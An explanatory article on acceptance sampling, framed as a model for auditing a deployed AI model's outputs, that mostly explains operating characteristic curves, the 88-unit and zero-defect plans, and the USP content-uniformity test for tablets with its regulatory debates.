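# Auditing a deployed AI model's outputs by acceptance sampling, on the pattern of tablet testing

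## How a sample decides whether a lot is accepted

Acceptance sampling is a quality-control method in which an inspector examines a random sample from a large collection of units and uses the result to accept or reject the whole collection. Drug makers use it when they assay a few tablets to help decide whether to accept a batch of many thousands. An auditor can do the same with a deployed AI model by drawing a few hundred answers from the millions it has produced, judging each against a written standard, and giving a single verdict on all of them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and is about a century old.

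Inspectors often can't test every item in a lot. An assay destroys the tablet, so testing the whole batch would leave nothing to sell. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the wartime example of an army that would have no bullets left to ship if it test-fired them all. Even when testing does no damage, testing every item may cost too much or take too long.

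Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the theory of acceptance sampling in the 1920s for the Bell telephone system, which bought and made parts in huge numbers. Their 1929 paper, *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out a way to protect the buyer at the least inspection expense. In 1942 they completed a set of tables for US Army Ordnance, and the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* traces the line from there to the post-war military standard MIL-STD-105. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces today's international standard back to MIL-STD-105. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so the items inspected need not be physical.

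### The terms

A unit is the single item inspected: one tablet, or one model output. The lot is the full set of units that one accept-or-reject verdict covers; for tablets the usual word is batch. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, advise building a lot from pieces made under essentially the same conditions, and keeping apart batches that probably differ in quality. A unit is defective if it fails the written standard. (Standards bodies tend to write "non-conforming" instead, because, as ISO warns, "defect" has legal connotations in product liability.)

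The simplest plan has two numbers, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector draws n units at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if the count is c or less. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes more elaborate plans. In a double plan, the inspector draws a second sample if the first is inconclusive. In a sequential plan, the inspector decides after each unit whether to stop. Both need fewer units on average, but the inspector can't know in advance how many units will need inspecting on a given day.

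Any plan that doesn't inspect every item can make two kinds of mistake. Consumer's risk is the probability that the plan accepts a lot with a defect rate judged unacceptable. Producer's risk is the probability that it rejects a lot with a defect rate judged acceptable. Each risk is meaningful only when stated with its defect rate, as in "a consumer's risk of 5% at 7% defective".

The operating characteristic curve plots the probability that the plan accepts a lot against the lot's true defect rate, so both risks can be read from it. The probability is 100% for a lot with no defects and falls as the defect rate rises. An ideal plan would accept every lot up to some limit on the defect rate and reject every lot above it, so its curve would drop vertically at that limit. The curve of a real plan falls more gradually, but larger samples make it steeper.

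In Dodge and Romig's scheme, the number of defectives found in the sample determines what to do next and is not an estimate of the lot's quality. The protection comes from following the same rule repeatedly. Under a plan with c = 2, the lot is accepted whether the sample has no defectives or two.

### The 88-unit plan

The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive allows instruments such as water meters to be checked by sampling from each lot. It sets limits at two points on the curve. A 95% chance of acceptance must correspond to a defect rate below 1%, and a 5% chance to a rate below 7%. In *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, Müller (2019) found that the plan whose curve runs just under both points uses a sample of 88 units and an acceptance number of 2.

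The calculation needs only the binomial formula. Suppose a fraction p of a very large lot is defective. Each random draw then has probability p of producing a defective unit. That probability belongs to the draw and not to any particular unit, which matters once the units are as unlike one another as a chatbot's answers. The chance of exactly k defectives in n draws is C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws are the defective ones. The plan accepts on zero, one or two defectives, so the probability of acceptance is the sum of three terms:

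(1 − p)^88 + 88 · p · (1 − p)^87 + 3,828 · p² · (1 − p)^86

At p = 0.01 the terms are 0.413, 0.367 and 0.161, which add up to 0.941. At p = 0.07 they are 0.0017, 0.0112 and 0.0365, which add up to 0.049. So the plan accepts about 94% of lots that are 1% defective, a producer's risk of 5.9%, and about 5% of lots that are 7% defective, a consumer's risk of 4.9%. These figures assume that the inspector never misjudges a unit.

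Computing the same sum at other defect rates gives the rest of the curve. The last column shows a smaller plan, which samples 42 units and allows no defectives. Müller found that this is the smallest zero-defect plan that satisfies the directive for large lots.

| True defect rate | Accepted by 88 units, c = 2 | Accepted by 42 units, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.0% | 81.0% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 65.6% |
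| 2% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| 3% | 50.6% | 27.8% |
| 5% | 17.8% | 11.6% |
| 7% | 4.9% | 4.7% |

The middle rows of the table matter as much as the ends. A lot at 3% defective, three times the acceptable rate, passes the 88-unit plan about half the time. Passing a test with a 7% limit and a 1% target therefore doesn't show that a lot's defect rate is close to 1%.

Raising the acceptance number lowers the producer's risk but raises the consumer's. With 88 units and c = 3, the chance of accepting a lot that is 1% defective rises to 98.8%, but the chance of accepting one that is 7% defective also rises, from 4.9% to 12.8%. Lowering both risks together requires inspecting more units.

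Müller points out an oddity in the directive's wording. Under the reading that legal authorities have settled on, a lot that is exactly 1% defective must have *less* than a 95% chance of acceptance. This sets a minimum for the producer's risk (the chance that such a lot is rejected) but no maximum, whereas textbooks usually set a maximum. It also explains why the plan's chance of accepting such a lot is 94.1%, just under 95%.

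### Accepting only a clean sample

With c = 0 the formula shrinks to its first term. A lot with defect rate p passes only if all n draws come up good, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. To hold the consumer's risk at 5% or less, the sample has to be large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The right-hand side is 58.4 for a limit of 5% defective and 298.1 for a limit of 1%, so the plans need 59 and 299 units. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a close estimate (60 and 300), because ln(0.05) is nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A limit ten times tighter therefore requires about ten times as many units.

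The zero-defect rule is easy to explain, and for a given consumer's risk it needs the smallest sample of any single-sample attributes plan. Its disadvantage for the producer is that it often rejects lots with few defectives. The 59-unit plan rejects 45% of lots that are only 1% defective, since one defective unit in the sample is enough. Dodge and Romig calculated how much inspection this causes for lots of 1,000 pieces, with a consumer's risk of 10% at 3% defective and a factory that normally produces 0.45% defectives. In their procedure, a failed sample means inspecting the rest of the lot. A zero-defect sample of 75 fails 28.7% of the time at that normal rate, which brings the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. A sample of 170 with two defectives allowed fails only 4.2% of the time, which lowers the average to 205.

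None of these formulas includes the lot size, so a sample need not be a fixed percentage of the lot. The chance that a draw hits a defective unit depends on the defective share of the lot, whether the lot holds ten thousand units or ten million. Lot size matters only when the sample uses up a large part of the lot, because each good unit removed then leaves the remainder slightly richer in bad ones. Even then, the effect is small. By Müller's exact calculation for finite lots, the zero-defect plan for a 7% limit needs 42 units for any lot of 3,064 or more, and 34 for a lot of 100. The ISO tables call for larger samples from larger lots, up to 800 units for the instrument lots Müller considers, but he finds nothing in the directive's two conditions that requires this.

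### Plans that use measurements

The plans so far are all attributes plans, which only count defective units. Under a variables plan, a lot is accepted or rejected based on the mean and standard deviation of measurements, which are assumed to follow a particular distribution, nearly always the normal. The pharmacopoeia's tablet test also combines a mean with a measure of spread.

The textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans* gives an example. Heavy-duty bags must carry at least 100 kg, and the standard deviation is 8 kg, based on past experience. The inspector tests ten bags, finds a mean of 110 kg, and divides the margin of 10 kg by 8 to get 1.25. The plan requires about 1.6, so the lot fails, even though all ten bags may well have held 100 kg. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts too large a share of the lot below 100 kg.

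Variables plans need fewer units because a measurement shows how far a unit is from the limit, while a pass-or-fail result shows only which side it fell on. Twenty tablets that all measure close to the target are better evidence about the lot than twenty known only to have passed. The same chapter compares three plans that each carry a 5% risk of rejecting a lot that is 1% defective and a 10% risk of accepting one that is 4.6% defective. The attributes plan takes 172 units and the variables plan takes 63, or 21 if the standard deviation is already known. The gap depends on the defect rates and risks chosen, and it can be smaller. *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026) reports that attributes plans typically need around 50% more units.

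A variables plan also depends on assuming the right distribution. It calculates the share of units beyond the limit from a curve fitted to the middle of the data, often when the sample contains no defective units. If the real distribution has a fatter tail than the normal one, or a small separate cluster of very bad units, the calculated share can be far too low. Truong and colleagues offer plans for skewed measurements between 0 and 1, but these also assume a particular distribution. An attributes plan needs no such assumption, and it is the natural choice when the inspector can record only whether a unit passed or failed, as is common with AI outputs.

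### The usual misreading of consumer's risk

A consumer's risk of 5% means that a bad lot has a 5% chance of being accepted. People often confuse this with the chance that an accepted lot is bad, which depends on how many bad lots come in for inspection. The plan contains no information about that number.

Suppose a poor supplier submits 10,000 lots under the 88-unit plan, of which 9,500 are bad (7% defective) and 500 are good (1% defective). The plan accepts 4.94% of the bad lots, or 469, and 94.13% of the good ones, or 471, so about half of the 940 accepted lots are bad. If the mix is reversed, with 500 bad lots and 9,500 good ones, the plan accepts about 25 bad lots and 8,942 good ones, so roughly 0.3% of accepted lots are bad. If every submitted lot were 7% defective, every accepted lot would be bad. The plan and its consumer's risk are the same in all three cases.

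In general, if a fraction b of submitted lots is bad, α is the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk, the bad share of accepted lots is

bβ / (bβ + (1 − b)(1 − α))

and nobody can work it out without some idea of b. The same caution applies to the common gloss on a clean sample of 59, that the inspector is now "95% sure" the defect rate is under 5%. What the arithmetic supports is narrower: a lot at 5% or worse would have produced a clean sample at most one time in twenty.

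Dodge and Romig also offered a second kind of protection, for buyers who care about the average quality of all the lots they receive. They date it to 1927, three years after the idea of consumer's risk. Inspectors check every unit in each rejected lot and replace the defective ones. With the poor supplier above, the 9,060 rejected lots would then contain no defective units, and the average defect rate across all 10,000 lots would be about 0.4%, even though half of the lots accepted on the sample alone would still be bad. For large lots under the 88-unit plan, the long-run average cannot exceed about 1.6%, whatever the supplier sends. This protection works only if inspection leaves the unit usable, and Dodge and Romig limited their tables mainly to tests of that kind. It doesn't work for tablet assays, because they destroy the tablets they test.

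## The content-uniformity test for tablets, step by step

A tablet with too little drug may leave an illness untreated, and one with too much may harm the patient. Neither fault is visible. In *Content Uniformity (CU) testing for the 21st Century*, Lostritto (2012), then an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), points out that doctors can't count on noticing these faults in their patients either, because responses to a drug vary so much anyway. Lostritto gives the example of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust for each patient. Some neighbouring strengths are less than 10% apart. A 150-microgram tablet missing a tenth of its drug holds 135 micrograms, which is less than a good tablet of the next strength down, 137 micrograms.

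*〈905〉 Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023) sets out the rules for the test. It is a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia (USP), the book of quality standards for medicines sold in the United States. The European and Japanese pharmacopoeias have harmonised texts, and FDA's *Q4B Annex 6 Uniformity of Dosage Units General Chapter* passes on an international recommendation to treat the three as interchangeable, subject to conditions. Contents are given as a percentage of the label claim, the amount of drug per tablet stated on the label.

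A separate test checks the lot's average. According to USP's *FAQs*, the laboratory pools several tablets for this test and analyses them together, typically against limits of 90% and 110% of the label claim. Pooling hides differences between tablets. If half of them held 50% of the label claim and half held 150%, the average would still be 100%. The content-uniformity test therefore measures tablets one at a time.

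### The procedure

1. Take at least 30 tablets from the lot and assay 10 of them individually.
2. Compute their mean and standard deviation s, and from these the acceptance value, |M − mean| + ks. Here k is 2.4, and M is a reference value at or near the mean.
3. If the acceptance value is 15.0 or less, the sample passes and testing stops.
4. Otherwise, assay the other 20 tablets and recompute the acceptance value from all 30, with k = 2.0. The sample passes if the new value is 15.0 or less and no single tablet lies below 0.75M or above 1.25M.

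A pass here doesn't by itself justify releasing the batch.

The limit on the acceptance value is 15.0 at both stages. The chapter also uses 25.0 to set the range for single tablets, and people confuse the two. Lostritto's slides give 25.0 as the second-stage limit on the acceptance value. A laboratory that wrote to USP had made the same mistake. Its first ten tablets averaged 105.9 with a standard deviation of 5.0, which gave an acceptance value of 16.4, and the value was still 16.4 after 20 more tablets. The laboratory asked whether this passed because it was under 25, but it fails because it is over 15.0.

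For some kinds of tablet, the laboratory may weigh individual tablets instead of assaying them. The tablet must be uncoated or film-coated, and it must contain at least 25 mg of the drug, making up at least 25% of its weight. The laboratory measures the average content A of a representative sample, weighs ten tablets, and estimates each tablet's content as its weight times A, divided by the mean weight. It then calculates the acceptance value as before. This method assumes that the drug is evenly mixed, so that a tablet 3% heavier than average also holds 3% more drug. The European and Japanese texts also allow weighing in some cases where USP doesn't.

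### What the acceptance value measures

The acceptance value adds how far the average is off target to a measure of how much the tablets differ from one another. A lot can pass with some of each, but more of one leaves less room for the other. The test is much like the variables plan for the heavy-duty bags, except that tablets have both a lower and an upper limit.

For a maker aiming at 100% of the label claim, the first term, |M − mean|, is zero when the sample mean lies between 98.5% and 101.5%, because M is then set equal to the mean. USP calls this range the indifference zone. Outside it, M is the nearer edge, so a sample mean of 95% adds 3.5 points rather than 5. Ignoring small deviations makes some sense because the mean of ten tablets is itself uncertain. If the true mean is exactly 100% and the standard deviation is 5 points, about a third of samples will still have a mean outside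 the zone.

Some makers have an approved target above 100%. A target above 101.5% replaces 101.5% as the upper edge of the zone. One of USP's examples has a target of 107.5% and a standard deviation of 3 in ten tablets. A sample mean of 109.5% is then 2.0 points above the target, and the acceptance value is 2.0 + 7.2 = 9.2. With a target of 100%, the same tablets would have an acceptance value of 15.2 and go to the second stage. The target must be the intended content of the finished tablet. A maker who adds 2% extra drug only to make up for losses during processing still has a target of 100%.

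The second term, ks, is a margin for spread. When the mean is inside the zone, an acceptance value of 15.0 or less means that the interval mean ± ks extends no more than 15 points either side of the mean. This can be read as a tolerance interval, a range calculated from a sample to contain a stated share of the lot with stated confidence. By a standard approximation for normal distributions, mean ± 2.4s from ten tablets contains at least 90% of the lot with about 86% confidence, and mean ± 2.0s from thirty tablets does so with about 88% confidence.

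The multiplier k can fall as the sample grows without much change in the assurance the interval provides. A standard deviation computed from ten tablets has a typical error of about 24%, compared with about 13% for thirty. The smaller sample needs a larger multiplier to allow for the chance that its tablets happened to be unusually alike.

Testing in two stages saves work on good lots, because a very uniform lot will nearly always pass on the first ten assays. A poor result from ten tablets may be bad luck, so the second stage tests twenty more to help determine whether it was. The first stage can't reject a lot, however bad the results are. It either passes the sample or sends it to the second stage, where the first ten results count among the thirty.

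### Three worked samples

USP publishes three sets of results so that laboratories can check their arithmetic. All values are percentages of the label claim.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 10 tablets | 100.40 | 99.10 | 98.98 |
| Standard deviation | 5.82 | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| Acceptance value, k = 2.4 | 13.97 | 15.84 | 15.60 |
| Mean of all 30 | not needed | 98.46 | 98.31 |
| Standard deviation | not needed | 5.35 | 7.38 |
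| Acceptance value, k = 2.0 | not needed | 10.73 | 14.94 |
| Lowest single tablet | 93.23 | 86.04 | 73.80 |
| Result | Pass at first stage | Pass at second stage | Fail |

In set 1 the mean is inside the zone, so M equals the mean and the acceptance value depends only on the spread. That value is 2.4 × 5.82 = 13.97, and the laboratory can stop after ten tablets.

Set 2 also has its mean inside the zone, but its acceptance value is 2.4 × 6.60, or 15.84, which is over the limit. All ten tablets are between 86% and 106%, so none would have counted as defective under a plan that only counted tablets outside 85% to 115%. One tablet at 86.04% accounts for over 40% of the squared deviations from the mean. The next twenty tablets vary less, which brings the standard deviation of all thirty down to 5.35. The mean of all thirty is 98.46%, just below the zone, so M is 98.50 and the acceptance value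 is 0.04 + 2 × 5.35, or 10.73 before rounding. The thirty tablets would have passed comfortably even with the stricter multiplier of 2.4.

Set 3 starts much the same way. Nine of the first ten tablets are between 96% and 105%, and one is at 82.26%. This time the next twenty tablets are no better, and the standard deviation rises to 7.38. The acceptance value still falls to 14.94 because k has dropped from 2.4 to 2.0. With k at 2.4, it would have been 17.9. But one tablet contains 73.80% of the label claim, below the permitted minimum of 73.875% (0.75 × 98.5%). The sample fails only because of that tablet, which misses the limit by 0.075 percentage points.

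### Why single tablets have their own limit

The first stage needs no such limit, because one tablet in ten that is far from the rest raises the standard deviation enough to push the acceptance value above 15. Even if the other nine are identical, the odd tablet can be at most 17.8 points from the mean and still pass. With thirty tablets the same calculation gives 39.7 points, because a single tablet has less effect on the standard deviation.

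Suppose that twenty-nine tablets hold exactly 100% and one holds 65%. If the bad tablet is among the first ten, the acceptance value is about 28.6 and the laboratory assays the other twenty. The standard deviation of all thirty is then 6.4, the mean is still inside the zone, and the acceptance value is 12.8. Without the limit on single tablets, this sample would pass. (If the bad tablet is among the other twenty, the sample passes at the first stage and nobody ever assays it.)

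Hu and LeBlond (2011), in *Assessment of Large-Sample Unit-Dose Uniformity Tests*, describe the limit as a failsafe against a serious accidental fault that a small sample might otherwise miss. It is a weak failsafe, because it amounts to a zero-defect attributes plan with 30 units. If 1% of the tablets in a lot are outside the permitted range, a sample of 30 will include none of them 74% of the time.

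The limit also discourages makers from testing more tablets, since every extra tablet is another chance to fail. If one tablet in a thousand is outside the range, a sample of 30 has a 97% chance of containing none, but a sample of 1,000 has only a 37% chance. This is a practical problem because some factories can now measure large numbers of tablets on the production line without destroying them. USP's *〈1099〉 Limit on Number of Large Deviations When Assessing Content Uniformity* acknowledges that uncertainty about the rule may discourage larger samples. It provides a way to limit the number of tablets outside the range when more than 30 are tested, but is not meant to replace the test in chapter 905.

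### The chance of passing

Bergum and Li (2007), in *Acceptance Limits for the New ICH USP 29 Content-Uniformity Test*, show how to calculate a lot's chance of passing from its true mean and standard deviation, if the tablets' contents roughly follow a normal distribution. In samples from a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation vary independently, so integrating over both gives the chance that the acceptance value is 15 or less. Combining the two stages is harder because they share ten tablets. Bergum and Li calculate the chance of passing each stage separately, take the larger as a lower bound, and find by simulation that it is fairly close to the true figure.

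The table below covers lots with a true mean of exactly 100%. The first five rows use estimates from *A Variable Sampling & Acceptance Polygon Approach for Content Uniformity*, based on an approximation that errs on the strict side. The last row comes from Hu and LeBlond's simulations. The middle column follows from the normal distribution.

| True standard deviation | Tablets outside 85% to 115% | Approximate chance of passing |
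|---|---|---|
| 5.62 | 0.8% | 99% |
| 6.07 | 1.4% | 95% |
| 6.34 | 1.8% | 90% |
| 6.70 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 7.50 | 4.6% | 50% |
| 9.4 | 11% | 10% |

If a tablet outside 85% to 115% counts as defective, the test has a consumer's risk of 10% at 11% defective and a producer's risk of about 10% at 2% defective. The smallest single-sample attributes plan that does as well at both points needs 47 tablets and allows two defectives. The pharmacopoeia's test needs between 10 and 30 because it uses measurements, but this smaller sample depends on the assumption that they are normally distributed. A lot with nearly 5% defective still passes about half the time.

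The second stage lets many more borderline lots pass. A lot with a standard deviation of about 6.4 has a 50% chance of passing on the first ten tablets, but nearly a 90% chance over both stages.

A lot whose mean is off target has to be more uniform to have the same chance of passing. A lot has a roughly even chance when |M − mean| + 2 × the standard deviation equals 15, using the lot's true values. That allows a standard deviation of 7.5 if the true mean is 100%, 5.75 if it is 95%, and 3.25 if it is 90%. At 83.5%, the tablets would have to be identical. Hu and LeBlond found that lots with the same share of tablets outside 85% to 115% have about the same chance of passing for any true mean from 94% to 100%.

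*Isoniazid, Pyrazinamide and Rifampicin Content Variation in Split Fixed-Dose Combination Tablets* shows that the test can detect a real loss of uniformity. The tuberculosis tablets in the study contain three drugs, each of which has to pass separately. Whole tablets passed at the first stage for all three, with acceptance values of 12.6, 8.6 and 14.0. Halves failed both stages for every drug. Two of the drugs came close to passing, at 15.5 and 15.2, but the value for rifampicin was 30.0. Thirds did worse, with second-stage values between 30 and 42. After the researchers adjusted for the weight of each piece, pyrazinamide passed in halves, so uneven splitting explained only part of the problem.

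### Does the zone around the target bias the test?

In 2011 two FDA statisticians, Meiyu Shen and Yi Tsong, argued that the indifference zone biases the test. A year later Lostritto, who thanks them both in his slides, also objected that the zone rewards a sample mean that is off target. A maker whose tablets average 98.5% supplies 1.5% less drug than the label states, but the shortfall does not raise the acceptance value.

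The allowance also applies to lots outside the zone. M never goes below 98.5%, so the deviation counted for any lower mean is 1.5 points less than its distance from 100%. At the first stage, ten tablets averaging 95% can have a standard deviation of up to 4.8, compared with 4.2 if M were fixed at 100%. For a mean of 90%, the limits are 2.7 and 2.1. M also changes the limits for single tablets, as Lostritto notes. When the mean is 98.5% or less, the lowest permitted content is 73.875% instead of 75%.

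Hu and LeBlond calculated what share of a normally distributed lot would have to be between 85% and 115% to meet the acceptance value criterion if every tablet's content were known. The minimum is 95.45% of tablets when the true mean is 100%, and 95.96% when it is 96%. It dips to about 95.0% when the mean is 98.5%, the edge of the zone, so a lot there could have about 5.0% of its tablets outside the range, compared with 4.5% for a lot exactly on target. This bias is real but small, and thirty tablets are too few to tell such lots apart reliably.

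A patient who takes levothyroxine every day is affected by the tablets' average content as well as by the share of tablets outside 85% to 115%. Specifications at the time allowed the drug to lose up to 10% of its potency before the expiry date, and a lot that had lost that much could still pass the uniformity test if its tablets were similar enough. Removing the zone would tighten the test by only 1.5 points. Lostritto suggested a more direct fix for this drug, which was to keep the loss of potency below 5% and also require the tablets to pass the uniformity test.

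In its FAQs, USP doesn't directly answer the charge of bias. It says the harmonised test was shown to be at least as conservative as the one it replaced, which had separate limits on the relative standard deviation, on the number of tablets outside 85% to 115%, and on any tablet outside 75% to 125%. But a test can be stricter than its predecessor and still favour some lots over others.

Lostritto preferred the parametric tolerance interval test, which has no indifference zone and no limit on single tablets. His example uses fixed limits of 80% and 120%. The sample's standard deviation can be no larger than the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, divided by a constant, so any move of the mean away from 100% immediately reduces the permitted spread. The constant depends on the sample size and on the share of the lot that should lie between the limits. Hudson-Curtis and Novick (2016),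 in *Assessing Content Uniformity*, report that regulators and industry were still debating whether the existing standards were appropriate, and that this test was among the alternatives. The chapter that took effect in August 2023 keeps the indifference zone at 98.5% to 101.5%.

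## What batch release requires beyond passing the tablet test

A pass under chapter 905 shows that the ten or thirty tablets tested met the pharmacopoeia's standard. Drug makers have widely used the same test to decide whether to release a batch since the harmonised version appeared in 2007 (Zanon, Shi and Hanson, 2017, *Statistical Approach for CU Testing CPV Batches & Comparison with USP <905>*). This use treats a pass as evidence about the untested tablets. But under USP's general rules, quoted in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Demonstrating Capability to Comply with the Test for Uniformity*, statements about whether tablets meet the standard "apply only to the units tested", even though the procedure resembles a statistical one.

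Chapter 905 is a standard for tablets on the market. USP applies it from production to the expiry date, so a regulator or a hospital can test tablets long after the maker released them and expect them to pass. USP lets makers, buyers and regulators decide how often to test. An older edition of USP's general rules, *Applicability of Standards*, neither prescribes nor forbids extrapolating from the tested tablets to a larger population. A maker may therefore draw conclusions about a batch, but needs statistics from outside the chapter to support them.

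### What the US regulator requires

In August 2013 FDA explained in its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* why it had withdrawn a draft guidance on sampling powder blends and tablets. The draft included a routine batch test with limits taken from chapter 905. FDA wrote that the chapter's procedures and criteria "are not a statistical sampling plan" and that nobody should extrapolate their results to larger populations. It no longer supported the draft's criteria for batch release because they gave only limited statistical assurance about the batch. Chapter 905 is still the standard that tablets have to meet, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that FDA withdrew its support for the chapter.

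Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 211.165, *Testing and release for distribution*, a drug maker must test each batch in a laboratory against its final specifications, including the strength of each active ingredient, before releasing it. The maker must also have a written sampling plan that gives the number of units to test per batch. Under paragraph (d), the acceptance criteria must be adequate to assure that batches meet both their specifications and "appropriate statistical quality control criteria". The regulation doesn't specify which criteria are appropriate or set a consumer's risk, so the maker has to choose a plan and justify it.

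That plan need not be the pharmacopoeia's test. FDA's *CPG Sec. 420.400 Performance of Tests for Compendial Requirements on Compendial Products* (1980), a policy guide still in force, allows other scientifically sound methods for release, unless the maker has committed itself to the official one or no other is suitable. But the official method settles any dispute over whether a drug meets the standard. The maker therefore needs a release test that makes a later failure under chapter 905 unlikely.

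Chapter 905 is not a sampling plan, although it has an operating characteristic curve like any other accept-or-reject rule. Its user never has to choose a defect rate and a risk, and the resulting curve is lenient. A batch with a standard deviation of 7.5 passes about half the time, so it would pass both the maker's test and a later one by an inspector only about a quarter of the time. The chapter also doesn't specify where in the batch the tablets should come from.

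### Predicting whether a future sample would pass

ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a procedure for this problem, E2810-23, and FDA refers makers to an earlier edition. The maker measures a sample and looks up the largest standard deviation allowed for that sample size and mean. If the sample's standard deviation is no larger, the maker can state with 95% confidence that a future sample from the batch would have at least a 95% chance of passing chapter 905. Makers can choose other percentages, but only in advance.

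The limits come from two calculations that both assume tablet contents follow a normal distribution. The first finds every combination of true mean and true standard deviation that would give a batch at least a 95% chance of passing. On a graph of standard deviation against mean, these combinations fill the area under a curve. At a mean of 100%, the curve is at a standard deviation of about 6.1.

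The second calculation finds the true means and standard deviations that are compatible with the sample. On the same graph they form an upside-down triangle, with its point at the sample mean and a standard deviation of zero. The triangle widens towards the top because the sample mean estimates the true mean less precisely when tablets vary more. A sample is acceptable if the whole triangle fits under the curve.

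In ASTM's first example, sixty tablets have a mean of 98.6% and a standard deviation of 3.91. If the 5% risk is split equally between the mean and the standard deviation, the true standard deviation could be as high as about 4.8, and the true mean could then be anywhere from 97.2% to 100.0%. Even the worst of these combinations is under the curve. The sample's standard deviation is comfortably below 4.41, the published limit for sixty tablets with this mean. A sample exactly at the limit would be compatible with a true standard deviation of about 5.4 and a true mean of 97.0%, which is about where the triangle touches the curve.

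The 95% confidence corresponds to a consumer's risk of at most 5%. If a batch has less than a 95% chance of passing chapter 905, no more than one sample in twenty from it should meet ASTM's limits.

In a second example, seventy tablets have a mean of 97.8% and a standard deviation of 4.29. The table has no column for seventy, but interpolating between the limits for sixty and eighty (4.18 and 4.36) gives a limit of 4.27, which the sample's standard deviation exceeds by 0.02. Thirty tablets with the same mean and standard deviation would have an acceptance value of 9.3 under chapter 905, far below the limit of 15.0.

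The procedure doesn't allow for loss of potency during storage, so the maker has to allow for it separately. Suppose the average potency of the sixty tablets from the first example is likely to fall from 98.6% to 96.2% by their expiry date. The limit on the standard deviation at a mean of 96.2% is 3.71, so their standard deviation of 3.91 is too large. The maker can state that a sample taken at release would probably pass, but can't say the same for the whole shelf life.

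### The cost of a small sample

Ten tablets are a poor basis for a statement with 95% confidence. At a sample mean of 100%, ASTM's limit on the standard deviation is 2.81 for ten tablets, 4.18 for thirty, 4.78 for sixty and 5.69 for 500. A larger sample leaves less doubt about the batch, which shrinks the triangle and raises the limit.

This matters most to makers of good tablets. In a batch with a true mean of 100% and a true standard deviation of 4, only about one tablet in 5,000 lies outside 85% to 115%, and the batch almost always passes chapter 905. Yet a sample of ten would meet ASTM's limit only about 9% of the time, so the producer's risk, the chance that a good batch fails, is about 91%. That risk falls to a little under half with thirty tablets and about 4% with sixty.

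A maker could instead lower the confidence from 95% to 90%. This raises the limit for ten tablets from 2.81 to 3.21, but most samples from such a batch would still fail. Lowering the required chance of passing from 95% to 90%, with confidence kept at 95%, raises the limit only to 2.91.

### A tolerance interval in the familiar format

Zanon and colleagues wanted a release test that laboratories would find as easy to use as chapter 905. Their test also produces a single number with a limit of 15.0:

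|100 − mean| + ks ≤ 15.0

Here s is again the sample's standard deviation, but k is 2.664 for ten tablets and 2.521 for thirty. All tablets must also lie between 75% and 125% of the label claim. As in chapter 905, the laboratory assays twenty more tablets if the first ten score above 15.0. (The article's summary table gives 2.664 for the second stage too, but this appears to be a misprint. The article's own formula gives 2.521.)

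Like the acceptance value, the number can be read as a tolerance interval, which here must fit between 85% and 115%. The statistician James Bergum had earlier found that a batch has at least a 95% chance of passing chapter 905 if at least 98.58% of its tablets lie in that range. Zanon and colleagues therefore chose k so that the interval would contain 98.58% of the batch with 50% confidence. Because the formula measures distance from 100%, it has no indifference zone, and a sample mean of 98.5% adds 1.5 points to the number.

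The next table shows the largest standard deviation that each test allows. ASTM's limits are for 95% confidence.

| Sample | Chapter 905 | Zanon and colleagues | ASTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tablets, mean 100% | 6.25 | 5.63 | 2.81 |
| 10 tablets, mean 96% | 5.21 | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| 30 tablets, mean 100% | 7.50 | 5.95 | 4.18 |
| 30 tablets, mean 96% | 6.25 | 4.36 | 3.18 |

Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from the difference in confidence level. If Zanon and colleagues had required 95% confidence, their formula would give a k of about 4.26 for ten tablets and allow a standard deviation of 3.5 at a mean of 100%. ASTM's limit would still be lower, partly because its method assumes the worst plausible mean and standard deviation at the same time.

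The tests differ widely in strictness. The first of USP's published samples passed chapter 905 after ten tablets. Under the tolerance-interval test, the same ten tablets score 15.9, so the laboratory would have to assay twenty more. ASTM's limit on the standard deviation of ten tablets with that mean is 2.74, less than half the sample's 5.82.

A bare pass under chapter 905 gives little confidence that the batch would pass again. Zanon and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how much, working backwards from the largest standard deviation the chapter allows. At a sample mean of 100%, ten tablets that only just pass give about 34% confidence that the batch has a 95% chance of passing again. Thirty tablets that only just pass at the second stage give about 3%. The second figure is so low because the chapter's multiplier falls to 2.0, which allows a more variable sample, while the batch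 would have to be much more uniform than that sample to have a 95% chance.

Fifty per cent confidence is still a weak requirement. A batch with a mean of 100% and exactly 98.58% of its tablets between 85% and 115% has a true standard deviation of about 6.1. It would pass the two stages of the new test roughly 40% of the time, but ASTM's procedure would accept it at most 5% of the time. Zanon and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their test may be stricter than routine release needs. Whether they are right depends on what else the maker knows about the batch.

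### Batches that vary along the production run

Tablets from one batch can differ systematically. The powder may be poorly mixed, or it may separate on its way to the press, so tablets from the end of the run contain more drug than tablets from the start. A laboratory that takes all its tablets from one point in the run can't detect this difference. If it mixes tablets from the whole run and draws ten at random, the differences contribute to the standard deviation, but the laboratory can't tell what caused the variation.

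Drug makers therefore sample by location, meaning a point in the production run. The procedure from Zanon and colleagues starts with tablets from at least thirty equally spaced locations, including the beginning and end. The laboratory first assays ten tablets from roughly evenly spaced locations. If it needs the second stage, it assays one tablet from each of the other twenty locations.

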